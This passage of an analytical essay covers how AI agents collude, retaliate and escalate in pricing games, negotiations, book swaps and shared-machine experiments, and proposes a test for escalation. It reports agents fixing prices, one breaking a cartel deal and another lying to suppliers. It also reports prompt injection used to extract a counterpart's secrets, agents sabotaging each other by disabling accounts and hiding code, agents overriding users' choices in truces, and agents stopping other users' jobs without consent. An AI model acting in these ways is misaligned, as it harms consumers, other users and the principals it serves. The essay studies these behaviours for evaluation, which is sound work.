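0.103 ÷ (1 − 0.484) ≈ 0.20

or about 20 cents for each dollar. Under the second instructions, the figure was only about 3 cents. Fish and colleagues interpret this pattern as consistent with reward and punishment, although an agent that merely followed the market would produce it too.

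A reaction of 20 cents in the dollar is too weak to deter a price cut by itself. In Fish and colleagues' market, when the sellers charge p₁ and p₂, the first one sells

100 × e^(4(2 − p₁)) ÷ (e^(4(2 − p₁)) + e^(4(2 − p₂)) + 1)

units per round. Suppose both start at $1.92 and earn 33.8 each. One then cuts its price to $1.66, the most profitable choice if the other does nothing. The formula gives these profits per round:

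| Response of the other seller | Profit of the seller that cut | Profit of the other seller |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at $1.92 | 41.0 | 20.2 |
| Falls to $1.87, in line with the measured reaction | 39.0 | 22.3 |
| Matches the cut at $1.66 | 29.2 | 29.2 |

The price cut is profitable against a rival that reacts as weakly as the agents did on average, but only briefly against one that matches it. If the rival matches the cut one round later, two more rounds wipe out the gain. The agents may have expected a harsher response than they would have received. They might also have responded more strongly to a large cut than to the small price changes of ordinary play, which supplied most of the data.

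Agents matched one another's prices in a pricing game that Anthropic published in August 2026. The game had three to eight agents, all paying the same wholesale price and each seeking its own profit. When they had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately and had agreed on explicit price floors by round 3. In the first round, one agent warned the others that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". When Anthropic removed the direct channels, the agents matched prices to the penny through a public listings board. Equal prices alone would not prove collusion, because identical sellers in full competition also charge the same. Whether the matching shows collusion depends on how far the prices were above cost, which Anthropic's account does not give. But sellers that match prices this closely have little to gain from undercutting one another.

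An explicit agreement can still break down. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, had several models run competing vending machines in a simulation and email one another. *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its rivals to charge at least $2.15 for drinks that cost them $1.50, then immediately charged $2.14 itself. Claude Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. Opus sent Sol an angry email but declined to report the breach, and later matched the price of $2.14. Sol then asked the management to fine or disqualify Opus. Anyone monitoring only prices would have seen a one-cent drop and missed the escalation from undercutting to a demand for disqualification.

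A newer model can collude less than its predecessor. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 5 proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its games against other models. Its successor, Opus 5.5, considered and rejected collusion about 30 times and never took part. The comparison is not exact because the two models faced different competitors. Opus 5.5 also still lied to its suppliers.

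The set-up around a model can matter as much as the model. In Bichler and colleagues' experiments, language-model agents kept prices high when competing with one another if they saw the full history of both sellers' prices and chose one price each round. Agents that instead saw summaries of their own profits, and chose a range of prices with probabilities for the next 25 rounds, moved towards the competitive price. The two set-ups differ in several ways, so it is hard to tell which difference is responsible. When agents with different set-ups competed, one sometimes held its price high while the other repeatedly undercut it, and both prices stayed above cost.

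### Buyers and sellers want different amounts of retaliation

If Ruth's pricing agent never responds to a price cut, and her market works like the one in Fish and colleagues' study, a rival can charge less without starting a price war, and her customers may gain. But if the rival cuts its price and Ruth keeps hers the same, their profitable arrangement ends and her profit drops from 33.8 to 20.2, which is less than the 22.3 she would earn if both sellers charged the competitive price.

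Agents have shown the same conflict of interests. When Fish and colleagues paired an agent using the cautious instructions with one using the instructions about lower prices, the second charged less and earned more. The cautious agent also charged less than it did against another cautious agent, so buyers benefited too. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), a patient agent facing one that pursued only immediate profit settled at $1.65, below the collusive price of $1.80. One seller whose agent is quick to undercut may therefore help buyers more than several whose agents are slow to retaliate.

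A faithful agent would also reproduce differences between users. Fish and colleagues cite a study by Han, Huffman and Liu in which human managers with lower cognitive skills set lower prices, got into more price wars and made less profit. An agent that copied such a manager would make the company less money and charge its customers less. A designer who corrected this would help the company but might move the market towards collusion.

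Competition law limits how far a designer can take the seller's side. Daniel Glad, a US Justice Department official whom Fish and colleagues quote, warned companies that "'The model did it' is not compliance." But good intentions and a line in the instructions may not prevent collusion. Fish and colleagues told agents that profit now was better than profit later, which in theory should weaken the threat of future punishment. Prices hardly changed, at $1.685 compared with $1.689, and the agents wrote about price wars more often.

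### Circuit breakers and price limits

Financial markets already have safeguards that do not rely on traders' restraint. A circuit breaker halts trading after a large price move, and a price limit blocks trades outside a set range. In the United States, all share trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7 per cent below the previous day's close, and again at 13 per cent. A fall of 20 per cent ends trading for the day. After the flash crash, regulators added limits for individual shares, based on each share's average price over the previous few minutes.

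The evidence that these brakes work is mixed. During the flash crash, an automatic five-second pause in futures trading came just before prices began to recover, and the regulators' report found that selling pressure eased and buyers returned. This fits a collapse driven by feedback, because a pause interrupts the loop. In March 2020, at the start of the Covid pandemic, the 7 per cent breaker stopped trading on four days, but on one of them, 16 March, the index still closed about 12 per cent down. Investors were responding to real bad news, which a pause could not remove. It remains unclear how much further prices would have fallen on those days without the breakers.

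A badly designed circuit breaker may make a fall worse. In January 2016, China introduced one that paused trading after a 5 per cent fall and closed the market after 7 per cent. It closed the market early on two days in its first week, and the authorities then suspended it. Traders who expect a halt may rush to sell before it begins, which economists call the magnet effect. Only 2 percentage points separated the pause from the closure, so traders had good reason to sell quickly when trading resumed.

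Circuit breakers do not stop tacit collusion, because the prices barely move. Price limits can even encourage it. Many commercial pricing tools let a seller set a minimum and a maximum price, and a maximum would have stopped the textbook spiral early. But a limit that every seller knows can also serve as a target. In Bichler and colleagues' experiments, some agents periodically returned to the highest allowed price, which gave their rivals a high price to undercut. A shared minimum would likewise prevent a price war by protecting every seller from cheaper competition. A private limit for each agent avoids giving the others a target, provided the agent does not reveal it.

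## Judging the risk among negotiating agents

A pricing agent can respond to a rival only by setting a price, but a negotiating agent can also threaten, insult, stall, withdraw an offer or walk away, and people tend to respond in kind. Brett, Shapiro and Lytle, in *Breaking the Bonds of Reciprocity in Negotiations* (1998), found that negotiators often answered threats with threats, and that focusing on power or on who was in the right tended to produce one-sided agreements. Negotiators could break the pattern by replying with something other than a threat, such as a question about what the other side needed. Combining a threat with a constructive proposal also helped, as did pointing out that the two sides were just trading threats.

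A simple calculation shows how much one side can do alone. Let q be the chance that the party who received the first threat answers any given threat with another, and p the same chance for the party who started. The average number of threats, counting the first, is

(1 + q) ÷ (1 − p × q)

If each party answers a threat with another threat 90% of the time, one threat starts a run that averages ten threats. If the party who was threatened first answers only half the time, the average falls to 2.7, even though the other party still answers 90% of the time. A run of threats is not by itself escalation, because the threats may all be equally mild.

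Threats also sometimes work. *Personality Engineering with AI Agents* (Vaccaro and Curhan, 2026) cites an experiment by Sinaceur and Tiedens in which anger won concessions only from people with poor alternatives. For such people k is negative, at least for a while. Tomas may give way to an angry message from Ruth's agent if he has nowhere else to unload his van, but the same message may end the negotiation if the café across the road has offered him its yard.

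### A harder bargain, an impasse and an escalating exchange

Suppose Ruth would give up the six o'clock slot for anything above $20 a week, and Tomas would pay up to $40 for it. Any price in between splits a $20 weekly gain between them. Here are five ways the first week could turn out.

| Outcome | Ruth gains | Tomas gains | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deal at $30 | $10 | $10 | $20 |
| Harder bargain, deal at $37 | $17 | $3 | $20 |
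| Impasse | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Escalation that costs each side $6, then a deal at $30 | $4 | $4 | $8 |
| Escalation that costs each side $15, then an impasse | −$15 | −$15 | −$30 |

A harder bargain moves money from one bakery to the other, while an impasse loses the whole $20. Escalation refers to how the parties reach an outcome, so it can still end in a deal, as it occasionally did in Zhou and colleagues' trials. An impasse is sometimes the right result. If Tomas would pay only $15, for example, the agents should end the talks without a deal.

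An agent's average result mixes the first two problems together. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, separate them by counting a failed negotiation as zero, so that

average gain = share of negotiations that end in a deal × average gain per deal

When there is $20 to divide in each negotiation, an agent that closes 90 per cent of its negotiations and makes $9 on each deal averages $8.10 per negotiation. An agent that closes 60 per cent and makes $13.50 on each deal averages the same. Ruth might not care which agent she has, but Tomas would, because he averages $9.90 against the first and $3.90 against the second.

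### Warm and dominant agents

The largest body of evidence on agents' bargaining styles comes from a competition modelled on Axelrod's tournaments. Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, had 253 people from more than 50 countries write instructions for agents that then negotiated with one another. In one scenario, the agents haggled over the price of a chair, so one side's gain was the other's loss. In the other two, they negotiated several issues in a tenancy or a job offer, and both sides could gain by trading concessions. The first analysis covered about 120,000 negotiations. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, report that the competition later reached 182,812 negotiations and 286 prompt writers.

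Vaccaro and colleagues had a language model score each set of instructions for warmth, from 0 to 100. They defined a warm negotiator as one who is friendly and tries to understand the other side's needs without judging them. Warm agents reached deals more often, both over the chair and in the scenarios with several issues, where they also earned more points overall. In negotiations that ended in a deal, however, warm agents earned fewer points than cold ones, and dominant agents claimed more value than submissive ones. Warm agents did better overall mainly because they avoided impasses. They also made a better impression on their counterparts, which may matter to a user who has to deal with the same people again.

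These results concern the style an agent was given before anyone provoked it. The warmth and dominance scores came from the agent's instructions, and the main statistical model predicts an agent's result from its own scores, without including its counterpart's. We therefore learn about the baseline r from this study, but hardly anything about k.

A researcher could learn more from the competition's transcripts by scoring the hostility of each message and estimating how it depended on the message before, since every agent met every other. The results might apply mostly to older models, because every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini. Vaccaro and colleagues chose that model partly because it followed instructions more faithfully than the alternatives they tried.

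Some agents also used prompt injection, which means planting text in a message so that the other side's model treats it as an instruction. 凤凰网's *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times report, mentions an agent that used it to try to extract confidential information from its counterpart. A negotiating agent therefore has good reason to be wary, but if it treats every odd message as an attack, it will see provocation where there is none. Anthropic, which has been consulting law firms about how agents should negotiate, reportedly wants its agents to be sceptical without becoming paranoid.

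### Engineered personalities

Vaccaro and Curhan want researchers to set an agent's warmth and dominance deliberately, for example at 50 out of 100 each, and then map how every combination performs. They call this personality engineering. Their paper proposes a method and a research programme but reports no new experiments.

One advantage they claim for agents is that an agent can stay warm when the other side turns hostile, whereas human negotiators change their behaviour. They argue that an agent can also begin its next negotiation as though the hostile one had never happened. Such an agent would have a fixed baseline r and a k close to zero.

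I would not assume agents behave this way without testing them. Zhou and colleagues' agents often raised their demands when the other side pressed them, and on Moltbook hostile comments were more common after an earlier hostile one. Neither group of researchers had told agents to stay warm under attack, so a firm instruction might still work. The fresh start also depends on what the agent remembers. Without a record of Tomas, it can't hold a grudge against him, but it also can't know that he broke the last two agreements.

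A constant personality would be a fault in an agent meant to represent its user faithfully. Suppose a user, Ruth, is pleasant to people until they snub her. An agent set to her average warmth would be colder than she is to polite neighbours and more forgiving than she is to rude ones. The agent's designer would have to specify how its warmth should change with the treatment it receives.

Vaccaro and Curhan also draw on a theory of personality in which warmth invites warmth, dominance invites submission and submission invites dominance, so people have a positive k for warmth and a negative one for dominance. Two cold negotiators could make each other colder, but if one took charge, the other would tend to give way. A threat is both cold and dominant, so the theory doesn't clearly predict how someone will respond to it. Zhou and colleagues' aggressive pairs seldom settled into a leader and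 a follower, since most of them never reached an agreement.

Testing every pairing is feasible. Five levels of warmth and five of dominance make 25 personalities and 325 pairs, including pairs of identical agents. Running 100 negotiations for each pair would take 32,500 negotiations, well below the number in the competition. The tester should estimate k from the hostility the agents actually show, because Vaccaro and Curhan warn that raising assigned warmth from 60 to 70 may not have the same effect as raising it from 70 to 80.

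### Slow deals and bad deals

Agents rarely fail to agree when nobody has told them to be aggressive. Liang and Xu ran 9,840 negotiations between agents built on nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The buyer knew how strong demand would be, the seller did not, and the two bargained over a quantity and a payment. They agreed 98.9 per cent of the time, about as often as Zhou and colleagues' agents did when both were told to be fair.

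Liang and Xu's agents were slow, however. They took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with a game-theory benchmark of 1.25. Each further round reduced the value of the deal, and the two sides lost between 21 and 34 per cent of the most they could have made together because of the delay. Liang and Xu treat the shrinking value as a stress test rather than an estimate of the losses from real delays. Two agents that exchange offers within seconds would lose very little by taking three rounds, unless the goods were losing value quickly.

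The most capable models took longer than the least capable (3.25 rounds against 2.75) and captured more of the available value before discounting for delay (98.9 per cent against 91.0). They seem to have used rejected offers to search for better contracts, so these extra rounds should not be read as conflict. A monitor that flagged every long negotiation would flag many of the better ones. Whether the demands are moving together or apart is a better sign of conflict.

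A high rate of agreement can also hide agents that give way too easily, because a contract that loses money for one of the parties still counts as an agreement. The least capable models accepted such contracts in 19.2 per cent of negotiations, compared with 0.6 per cent for the middle group and zero for the most capable.

Ruth can drive a harder bargain without hostility. Bargaining theory predicts that the party who minds waiting less will get more, because that party can more easily refuse an offer. Liang and Xu told both agents how patient each side was, and this accounted for 90 per cent of the variation the experiment's design produced in how the agents divided the gains. A principal can give her agent more patience than she has, although the best setting depended on the model and on whether it was buying or selling. Someone who asks for an aggressive agent to get a better price may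 need a patient one instead.

A difference between models can also look like a difference in temperament. When both agents used models from the same company, the buyer's average share of the gains was 40 per cent with OpenAI's models, 50 per cent with Google's and 70 per cent with Alibaba's Qwen. If Tomas's agent sells too cheaply, the cause may be the model it runs on rather than Tomas. When Liang and Xu removed words and allowed only numerical offers, the buyer's share between two GPT-5-mini agents rose from 41.9 to 51.3 per cent. They did not provoke any of the agents, so the study cannot show how an agent would respond to a threat.

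A Yale analysis compares five leading models across 15,000 simulated negotiations to find which one comes out ahead and why. According to Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026), the university's announcement named neither the models nor the winner. A ranking of winners would in any case be better evidence of which models bargain hard than of which retaliate.

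### Ruthless agents in a book swap

In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and talked to Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read. Their agents then pitched, haggled and swapped on an open trading floor. The employees also ranked ten books so that Anthropic could check how well the agents understood them. An agent's ranking typically agreed with its owner's on 61 per cent of pairs, or about 27 of 45, compared with about half for guessing.

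Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short conversation. It concluded that the agents traded well and that the market fell short mostly because they knew too little about their owners. Anthropic then reran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions, and the model made more difference to the results than the instructions did. (Anthropic's earlier Project Deal had pointed the same way.)

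Agents told to be ruthless got slightly better results by bargaining harder, according to 凤凰网. Some of the more cooperative agents deliberately accepted lower-ranked books so that every agent could bring one home, which kept some participants from ending up with nothing. Neither result is evidence about retaliation, because an instruction to be ruthless mainly makes an agent bargain harder from the start.

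The small advantage may disappear if every owner chooses a ruthless agent. Ruthless agents may have done better partly because other agents gave way to them. If so, each owner has a reason to choose a ruthless agent whatever the others choose, but when they all do, no agents are left to give way. This is the prisoner's dilemma again, but now the owners are the players and their instructions to their agents are the moves.

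A cooperative agent that takes a worse book to help another person's agent serves its owner only if the owner would have done the same. Among colleagues, many owners probably would. One participant in Project Deal asked not to come across as a haggler because the buyers were coworkers. An agent this cooperative would represent its owner poorly in a market full of strangers. But a ruthless agent might fight hard for a book its owner liked less, since these agents ranked about two in five pairs of books in the wrong order.

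### Bargaining against a scripted opponent

Zhang and colleagues came closer to testing how agents respond to provocation. They had 13 language-model agents negotiate a price with simulated counterparts that followed rules the researchers had written. Each agent went through the same 1,800 negotiations. Some of the six kinds of counterpart based their next price heavily on the agent's recent behaviour, while others mostly followed their own hidden limits. One kind, labelled adversarial, bargained hard and sent messages meant to pressure the agent.

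The leading models nearly always made a deal when one was possible, so an evaluator who looked only at deals would have missed the differences in how much they gained and how well they judged the counterpart. The six main measures cover gains, agreements, errors of judgement and broken rules, but not the agent's own hostility.

The rules also require each new offer to move towards the other side, so an agent may not raise its demand after an insult, the behaviour Zhou and colleagues counted as escalation. It could still slow its concessions, refuse a reasonable price or send an insult back. To measure retaliation with this test, a designer would have to lift the restriction and score the messages.

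Part of the test would suit that purpose well, because the counterpart's tone affects only the wording of its messages and never the price it offers. A tester could have it make the same offers politely in one run and insultingly in another. If the agent concedes less in the insulting run, it is reacting to the insult.

Zhang and colleagues also separate an agent's beliefs about its counterpart from how it acts on them. The agent estimates the counterpart's limit, its urgency and whether its stance is conciliatory, neutral or aggressive. The researchers then repeat the negotiation twice, once after giving the agent the correct probabilities and once after telling it the actual values. Suppose Ruth's agent stops making concessions to a neutral counterpart in the ordinary run, but carries on normally once it knows that the counterpart is neutral. It had misread the counterpart, so lowering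 its k would address the wrong problem. If it still stops, the problem is how it reacts. Researchers can use this method to test Levine's distinction between a person's preferences and her beliefs about others on an agent, which is hard to do with a person.

Zhang and colleagues gave each of the 13 agents a price limit but no user's reactive preferences to carry out, and left the rest of its behaviour to the model. The test can therefore show how a model reacts by default, but not whether it would retaliate as Ruth wants.

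### Benefits for people who do not delegate

Agents can also improve a negotiation for the people around them. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people traded coloured chips in groups of three. Each colour was worth a different amount to each player, and nobody knew the others' values. On each turn, one player proposed a swap, such as seven red chips for three green, and the other two privately accepted or declined.

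Each participant played three games, with a different kind of help in each. An advisor suggested moves, a coach commented on the player's own plan, and a delegate made the move without asking. Participants could ignore the help on any turn. They preferred the advisor, but on average they earned most in the games where they could use the delegate.

About half of that advantage went to people who were not using the delegate, because they received better offers. Players without AI tend to propose cautious one-for-one swaps that look fair, which leave much of the possible gain unused. The delegate proposed uneven swaps that left both sides better off. In groups that played entirely without AI, people captured 53.7 per cent of the possible gains, and access to the delegate added about 8 percentage points.

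The size of this gain is uncertain. A difference that large would arise by chance about 3 per cent of the time (p = 0.034), or 10 per cent after correcting for the three kinds of help tested. In addition, the groups without AI came from an earlier study with 72 participants. Zhu and colleagues matched the recruitment, pay and interface but did not assign people at random between the two studies.

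Players in the experiment could refuse a swap out of spite, but they had almost no way to threaten or insult one another. The delegate was the same agent for everyone, and it looked for profitable trades without instructions from its user. Agents faithful to these players might have kept proposing one-for-one swaps, and then nobody would have received the better offers.

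## Testing a group of agents for escalation

The reaction matrix uses measurements of each agent alone to predict whether a group will settle, but agents may behave differently once they interact. Developers rarely check this before they release a model. Anderson found only two examples of group testing in system cards, the reports that accompany new models: some basic capability tests for Claude Opus 5 and the competition between vending machines.

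### Three agents rewriting one program

The most complete test of escalation so far is the software conflict in Anthropic's August 2026 report. Three copies of one Claude model each had to rewrite the same program, which ran on a shared machine. One copy had to use Rust, another Go and the third TypeScript. At first, none of them knew about the others. Anthropic did 120 four-hour runs for each model.

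With every model, the agents quickly assumed that somebody was obstructing them on purpose. They began to sabotage one another and protect their own work by disabling each other's accounts, repeatedly shutting down each other's programs and disguising their own code. The suspicion was wrong at first, because the other agents were only doing their jobs, but became correct once the sabotage started. Some agents later worked out that the others had conflicting instructions and were not hostile. These agents often apologised, removed their malicious code and asked for a human to step in.

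Anthropic sorted the runs into four kinds. A run ended by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up, and by truce if all three agreed on a way to stop. The rest never settled. With Mythos 5, 98 per cent of runs ended in a truce. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled.

No user had asked the agents to retaliate. Their task was to translate a program, so their hostility came from the models and the situation. A designer who sees a group escalate therefore needs to test the same model without the users' instructions before concluding that those instructions caused the escalation.

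More capable models were not always more peaceful. According to *notes on patterns and problems in emerging multiagent*, a reader's commentary on the results, Sonnet 5 reached truces more often than Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview and every other model except Mythos 5. Anthropic observes that a model better at carrying out tasks can also resort to force sooner.

The 98 per cent figure describes only how the runs ended. In some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent locked the others out, then undid the lockout and agreed to a truce. Anthropic counts such a run as a truce, although it involved serious escalation.

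Some truces also abandoned what users had asked for. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents agreed to compare the speed of the three versions and keep the fastest. The Rust agent had privately judged that Rust would probably win, and reminded itself not to appear to be picking a favourable measure. The other two agents politely conceded and gave up their assignments. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026) objects that the agents had taken over a decision that belonged to their users. The program could have only one replacement, so at least two of the three users would be disappointed, but the users might have preferred to settle the matter among themselves. They can still do so if the agents agree to stop and call a human.

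The same commentary warns against treating 98 per cent as a rate for ordinary use. The researchers chose tasks that were bound to conflict and gave the agents full control of the shared machine, two conditions that seldom occur together. All the agents were Claude models. Running one scenario 120 times gives a fairly precise estimate for that scenario, but is little help in estimating the rate in other settings, such as a loading bay.

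### Separate agents compared with one agent for everybody

A group of agents can do badly even when none of them retaliates, so a test for escalation has to distinguish retaliation from other causes of poor results. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared teams of agents, one for each user, with a single agent that served everyone. The comparison used 77 scenarios in four environments and up to five models, usually with 20 runs for each scenario and arrangement.

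In the first environment, researchers' agents shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. In the second, agents had to get corrections into a shared program before a deadline. The third was a fully booked clinic, where fitting in an urgent patient meant moving another patient. The table gives results for teams that could exchange messages, with Opus 5 first and Sonnet 5 second.

| Environment | Measure | Separate agents | One agent for all |
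|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Share of the best possible value | 30% and 12% | 64% and 32% |
| Software deadline | Share of the best possible value | 81% and 78% | 92% and 93% |
| Clinic | Urgent patient booked in time and displaced patient rebooked | 70.5% and 65.3% | 84.3% and 74.2% |

In the fourth environment, personal assistants arranged a group meal or trip, and one user had a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish. A single agent honoured the request about twice as often as a team did.

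Much of this loss came from inaction and poor communication. As the computing teams grew from four agents to 16, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever did anything fell from 66 to 10 per cent. Among the personal assistants, somebody had nearly always sent the request to the agent that placed the order, but when that agent paid, it had the message in front of it only 47 to 67 per cent of the time. The person who made the request could easily take an unread message for a snub, as Ruth's agent did with a slow reply.

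In the computing environment, GPT and Qwen agents interfered directly with other users' jobs, stopping them or cutting them back without consent an average of 3.9 to 7.1 times per run. Sonnet 5 agents did so 0.59 times on average, and Opus 5 agents never did. This count does not distinguish starting interference from responding to it, so it does not measure k. Runs with interference also usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario, so an evaluator who looked only at the group's total output would prefer teams whose agents interfered with one another.

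Different environments needed different fixes:

- **Computing budget.** Adding an agent with no jobs of its own to direct the others improved the Claude teams at every size. When Paliskara and colleagues also told it to rank jobs by value, groups of four and eight did better than a single agent serving everyone, but groups of 16 did not.
- **Software deadline.** A leader, a known order of priority and an early decision to drop the last correction raised both Claude models to 97 per cent, though with only five runs per scenario. Opus 5 agents did about as well without a leader once they knew the order.
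- **Clinic.** Instructions to book urgent patients the same day, to act on information from relatives and to finish booking before ending the call raised success to 95.3 per cent for Opus 5 and 91.8 per cent for Sonnet 5.
- **Personal assistants.** Letting only a leader pay made almost no difference. A software check that blocked payment until the agent had read its messages rescued 73 per cent of failed Opus 5 runs, compared with 46 per cent when the researchers simply ran them again. House rules against overriding others helped the Claude teams, but the overrides continued.

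More communication did not always help. In the clinic, Opus 5 agents succeeded 81.0 per cent of the time without a message channel and 69.5 per cent with one. Shared patient notes probably helped the agents that had no channel. Testers should therefore vary the channel rather than assume that talking will calm a group.

### Differences between models in repeated games

The repeated prisoner's dilemma is much simpler than a shared codebase, but it lets a researcher see exactly what an agent is responding to. In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write strategies for the game. Each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies under each of three styles of prompt. The researchers turned these into short programs that played 1,000-round matches with the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. A user could read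 such a program before letting it act, which is harder with an agent that decides move by move.

Aggressive strategies usually started by defecting. Cooperative and neutral ones mostly started by cooperating and then played something close to tit for tat, so even a user who asked for a cooperative agent got one that retaliates. With GPT-4o's basic prompt, a cooperative strategy earned 3.00 points a round against a cooperative opponent, while an aggressive one earned only 2.09. But against an aggressive opponent, the aggressive strategy earned more, 1.81 compared with 1.55. A user may therefore have good reason to want an aggressive agent once most other agents are aggressive.

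Willis and colleagues also gave each move a 10 per cent chance of turning into its opposite. Two players that always tried to cooperate would still average 2.89. GPT-4o's cooperative strategies averaged 2.62 against one another, but Claude's fell from 2.99 to 2.07, below the 2.25 that two players would get by choosing at random. Claude's average was 2.51 when it first planned for a realistic situation, such as a trade negotiation, described without game theory terms. The wording of a task may therefore change how well an agent handles mistakes, even when the payoffs stay the same.

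The researchers simulated groups of 12 players to see which attitude would spread. Successful players gradually replaced the others, roughly as users might copy whatever worked for their neighbours. When eight of the 12 started out aggressive, aggression took over in 66 per cent of simulations with GPT-4o's basic prompt and 36 per cent with Claude's. When the attitudes started in equal numbers, it took over in 14 and 4 per cent. Errors generally made aggression more likely to take over. Willis and colleagues suggest that aggression is harder to recognise, and so to punish, when any defection might be an accident.

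Work on newer models has produced conflicting results. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) found that the bias towards cooperation persisted in groups of 12. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) found that larger groups drifted towards selfish strategies and low payoffs for everyone. The studies differ in group size and in how successful strategies spread, and nobody yet knows which difference matters. For now, designers should not assume that agents that stay calm in a group of 12 will do so in a group of 200.

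In Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, the models chose each move themselves, playing against one another and against classic strategies such as tit for tat and grim. The researchers recorded how often each model cooperated after each of the four possible results of the previous round. A tester can get a rough reaction strength for a two-move game from two of these numbers:

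k ≈ (chance of cooperating after both cooperated) − (chance of cooperating after only the other defected)

Tit for tat again scores 1, while a player that always cooperates scores 0. An agent that cooperates 95 per cent of the time after mutual cooperation and 35 per cent of the time after a betrayal scores 0.6.

Google's Gemini was the most ready to punish defection and exploit trusting opponents, OpenAI's models were more forgiving, and Anthropic's Claude was the most forgiving. The gap between Gemini and OpenAI's model depended heavily on how long matches were likely to last. When each match had a 10 per cent chance of ending after every round, the newer Gemini model cooperated 85 per cent of the time and OpenAI's 88 per cent. When the chance was 75 per cent, Gemini's rate fell to 2 per cent and OpenAI's rose to 96 per cent. Opponents had little chance to punish defection in such short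 matches, so Gemini's defections there look more like calculation than revenge.

These are old, small models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku), and Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament once. A company's reputation may not hold for its later models or other tasks. The OpenAI models that Paliskara and colleagues tested in 2026 often stopped other users' jobs, which is hard to reconcile with a forgiving character.

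Crisis simulations show similar behaviour at much higher imaginary stakes. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues had five language models, all now obsolete, play the governments of eight fictional nations. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and some runs ended in nuclear attacks. Kenneth Payne's 2026 study, *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of opposing nuclear powers. Threats provoked counter-escalation more often than compliance, which suggests a positive k, whereas deterrence would imply a negative one. A model may behave quite differently when booking a loading bay than when playing a president in a nuclear crisis. Also, neither study gave the models a user whose reactions they had to reproduce.

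### A test of whether users' retaliation makes a group escalate

None of these experiments varied how much retaliation the users wanted while keeping everything else the same. A test that did so could work as follows.

1. **Fix the task and the scale.** The agents need something to compete for and a way to settle. The tester scores actions from 0 to 10 before any run. At the loading bay, accepting a swap might score 0, withdrawing an offer 3, cancelling an agreed swap 6 and blocking the bay 10.
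2. **Measure each agent alone.** Scripted provocations give its r, its k and how long it stays hostile. If an instruction to retaliate does not change k, the tester has to fix that first, since the group test would otherwise say nothing about retaliation.
3. **Write down a prediction** for each group from the reaction matrix.
4. **Run the groups.** The tester varies the users' instructions, the model, the rate of misread signals and the mix of agents. The instructions could be to answer in kind, to answer harder, or not to retaliate at all, plus a version that doesn't mention retaliation. The mix could range from one retaliator among four agents to four.
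5. **Measure the results.** These include k within the group, the number of rounds until hostility stops changing, each user's losses and the losses of third parties, such as other tenants who cannot get their vans into the yard.
6. **Compare like with like.** Each retaliating group needs a no-retaliation group with the same model and the same rate of misreading. The difference between them estimates the effect of the users' retaliation.

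To create misread signals, the tester can alter what an agent sees, for instance by replacing an acceptance with silence, while recording what the other agent really did. If the tester chooses at random which messages to alter, the responses can also be used to estimate k. Suppose an altered message looks 3 points more hostile than the original, and agents respond to altered messages with 2.7 points more hostility on average. Then k is 2.7 ÷ 3 = 0.9. A heated topic might explain such a difference in hostile threads on Moltbook, but not here, because the messages were altered at random.

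In a small example, two identical agents each have a baseline of 0.3. Their k is 0.2 even when they are told not to retaliate, and 0.9 when they are told to respond as their users would. In the second column, each agent has a one in ten chance in every round of overestimating hostility by 3 points, which adds 0.3 on average to what it perceives. Average hostility then settles at (0.3 + 0.3 × k) ÷ (1 − k).

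| Instruction | No misreading | One signal in ten misread |
|---|---|---|
| Do not retaliate (k = 0.2) | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| Respond as the user would (k = 0.9) | 3.0 | 5.7 |

Misreading adds less than 0.1 points to the first pair's hostility but 2.7 to the second's. A test without misreading would therefore find that retaliation adds 2.6 points of hostility, about half the 5.25 it adds when agents sometimes misread signals. The harm to third parties could differ even more. If the other tenants have trouble getting in only when hostility is above 4, the retaliating agents do them no harm until they start to misread signals.

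The pairs also settle at different speeds. Without misreading, the first pair comes within 5 per cent of its final level in two rounds, but the second takes 29. A tester who stopped after ten rounds would record a level of about 2.0 for the second pair and might conclude that it was fairly calm. Testers should count runs that have not settled when time runs out as unsettled, because leaving them out would remove the worst cases and make the average time to settlement look shorter than it is.

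A test also needs enough runs to distinguish a real difference from chance. If five of 20 retaliating groups escalate, compared with one of 20 baseline groups, a gap at least that large would arise by chance nearly one time in five. A hundred runs of each would be safer, but they may be expensive. Four instructions, three models and three rates of misreading make 36 combinations, or 3,600 runs, before any mixed groups are added. Paliskara and colleagues' Opus 5 teams averaged about 46 million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) per run, so 3,600 runs at that rate would take more than 160 billion. A tester could run the whole set in a bargaining task that uses few tokens, then repeat the most worrying combinations and their baselines in a realistic environment.

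### How a result could mislead

A group of agents may show no escalation simply because its agents are inactive. In the largest of Paliskara and colleagues' computing teams, nine out of ten Sonnet 5 agents never acted, so they had no chance to feud. The tester should therefore report how many agents took part and how much of the task they finished. Anthropic's category of passivity raises a similar problem, because a run in which two agents give up is calm but leaves their users with nothing.

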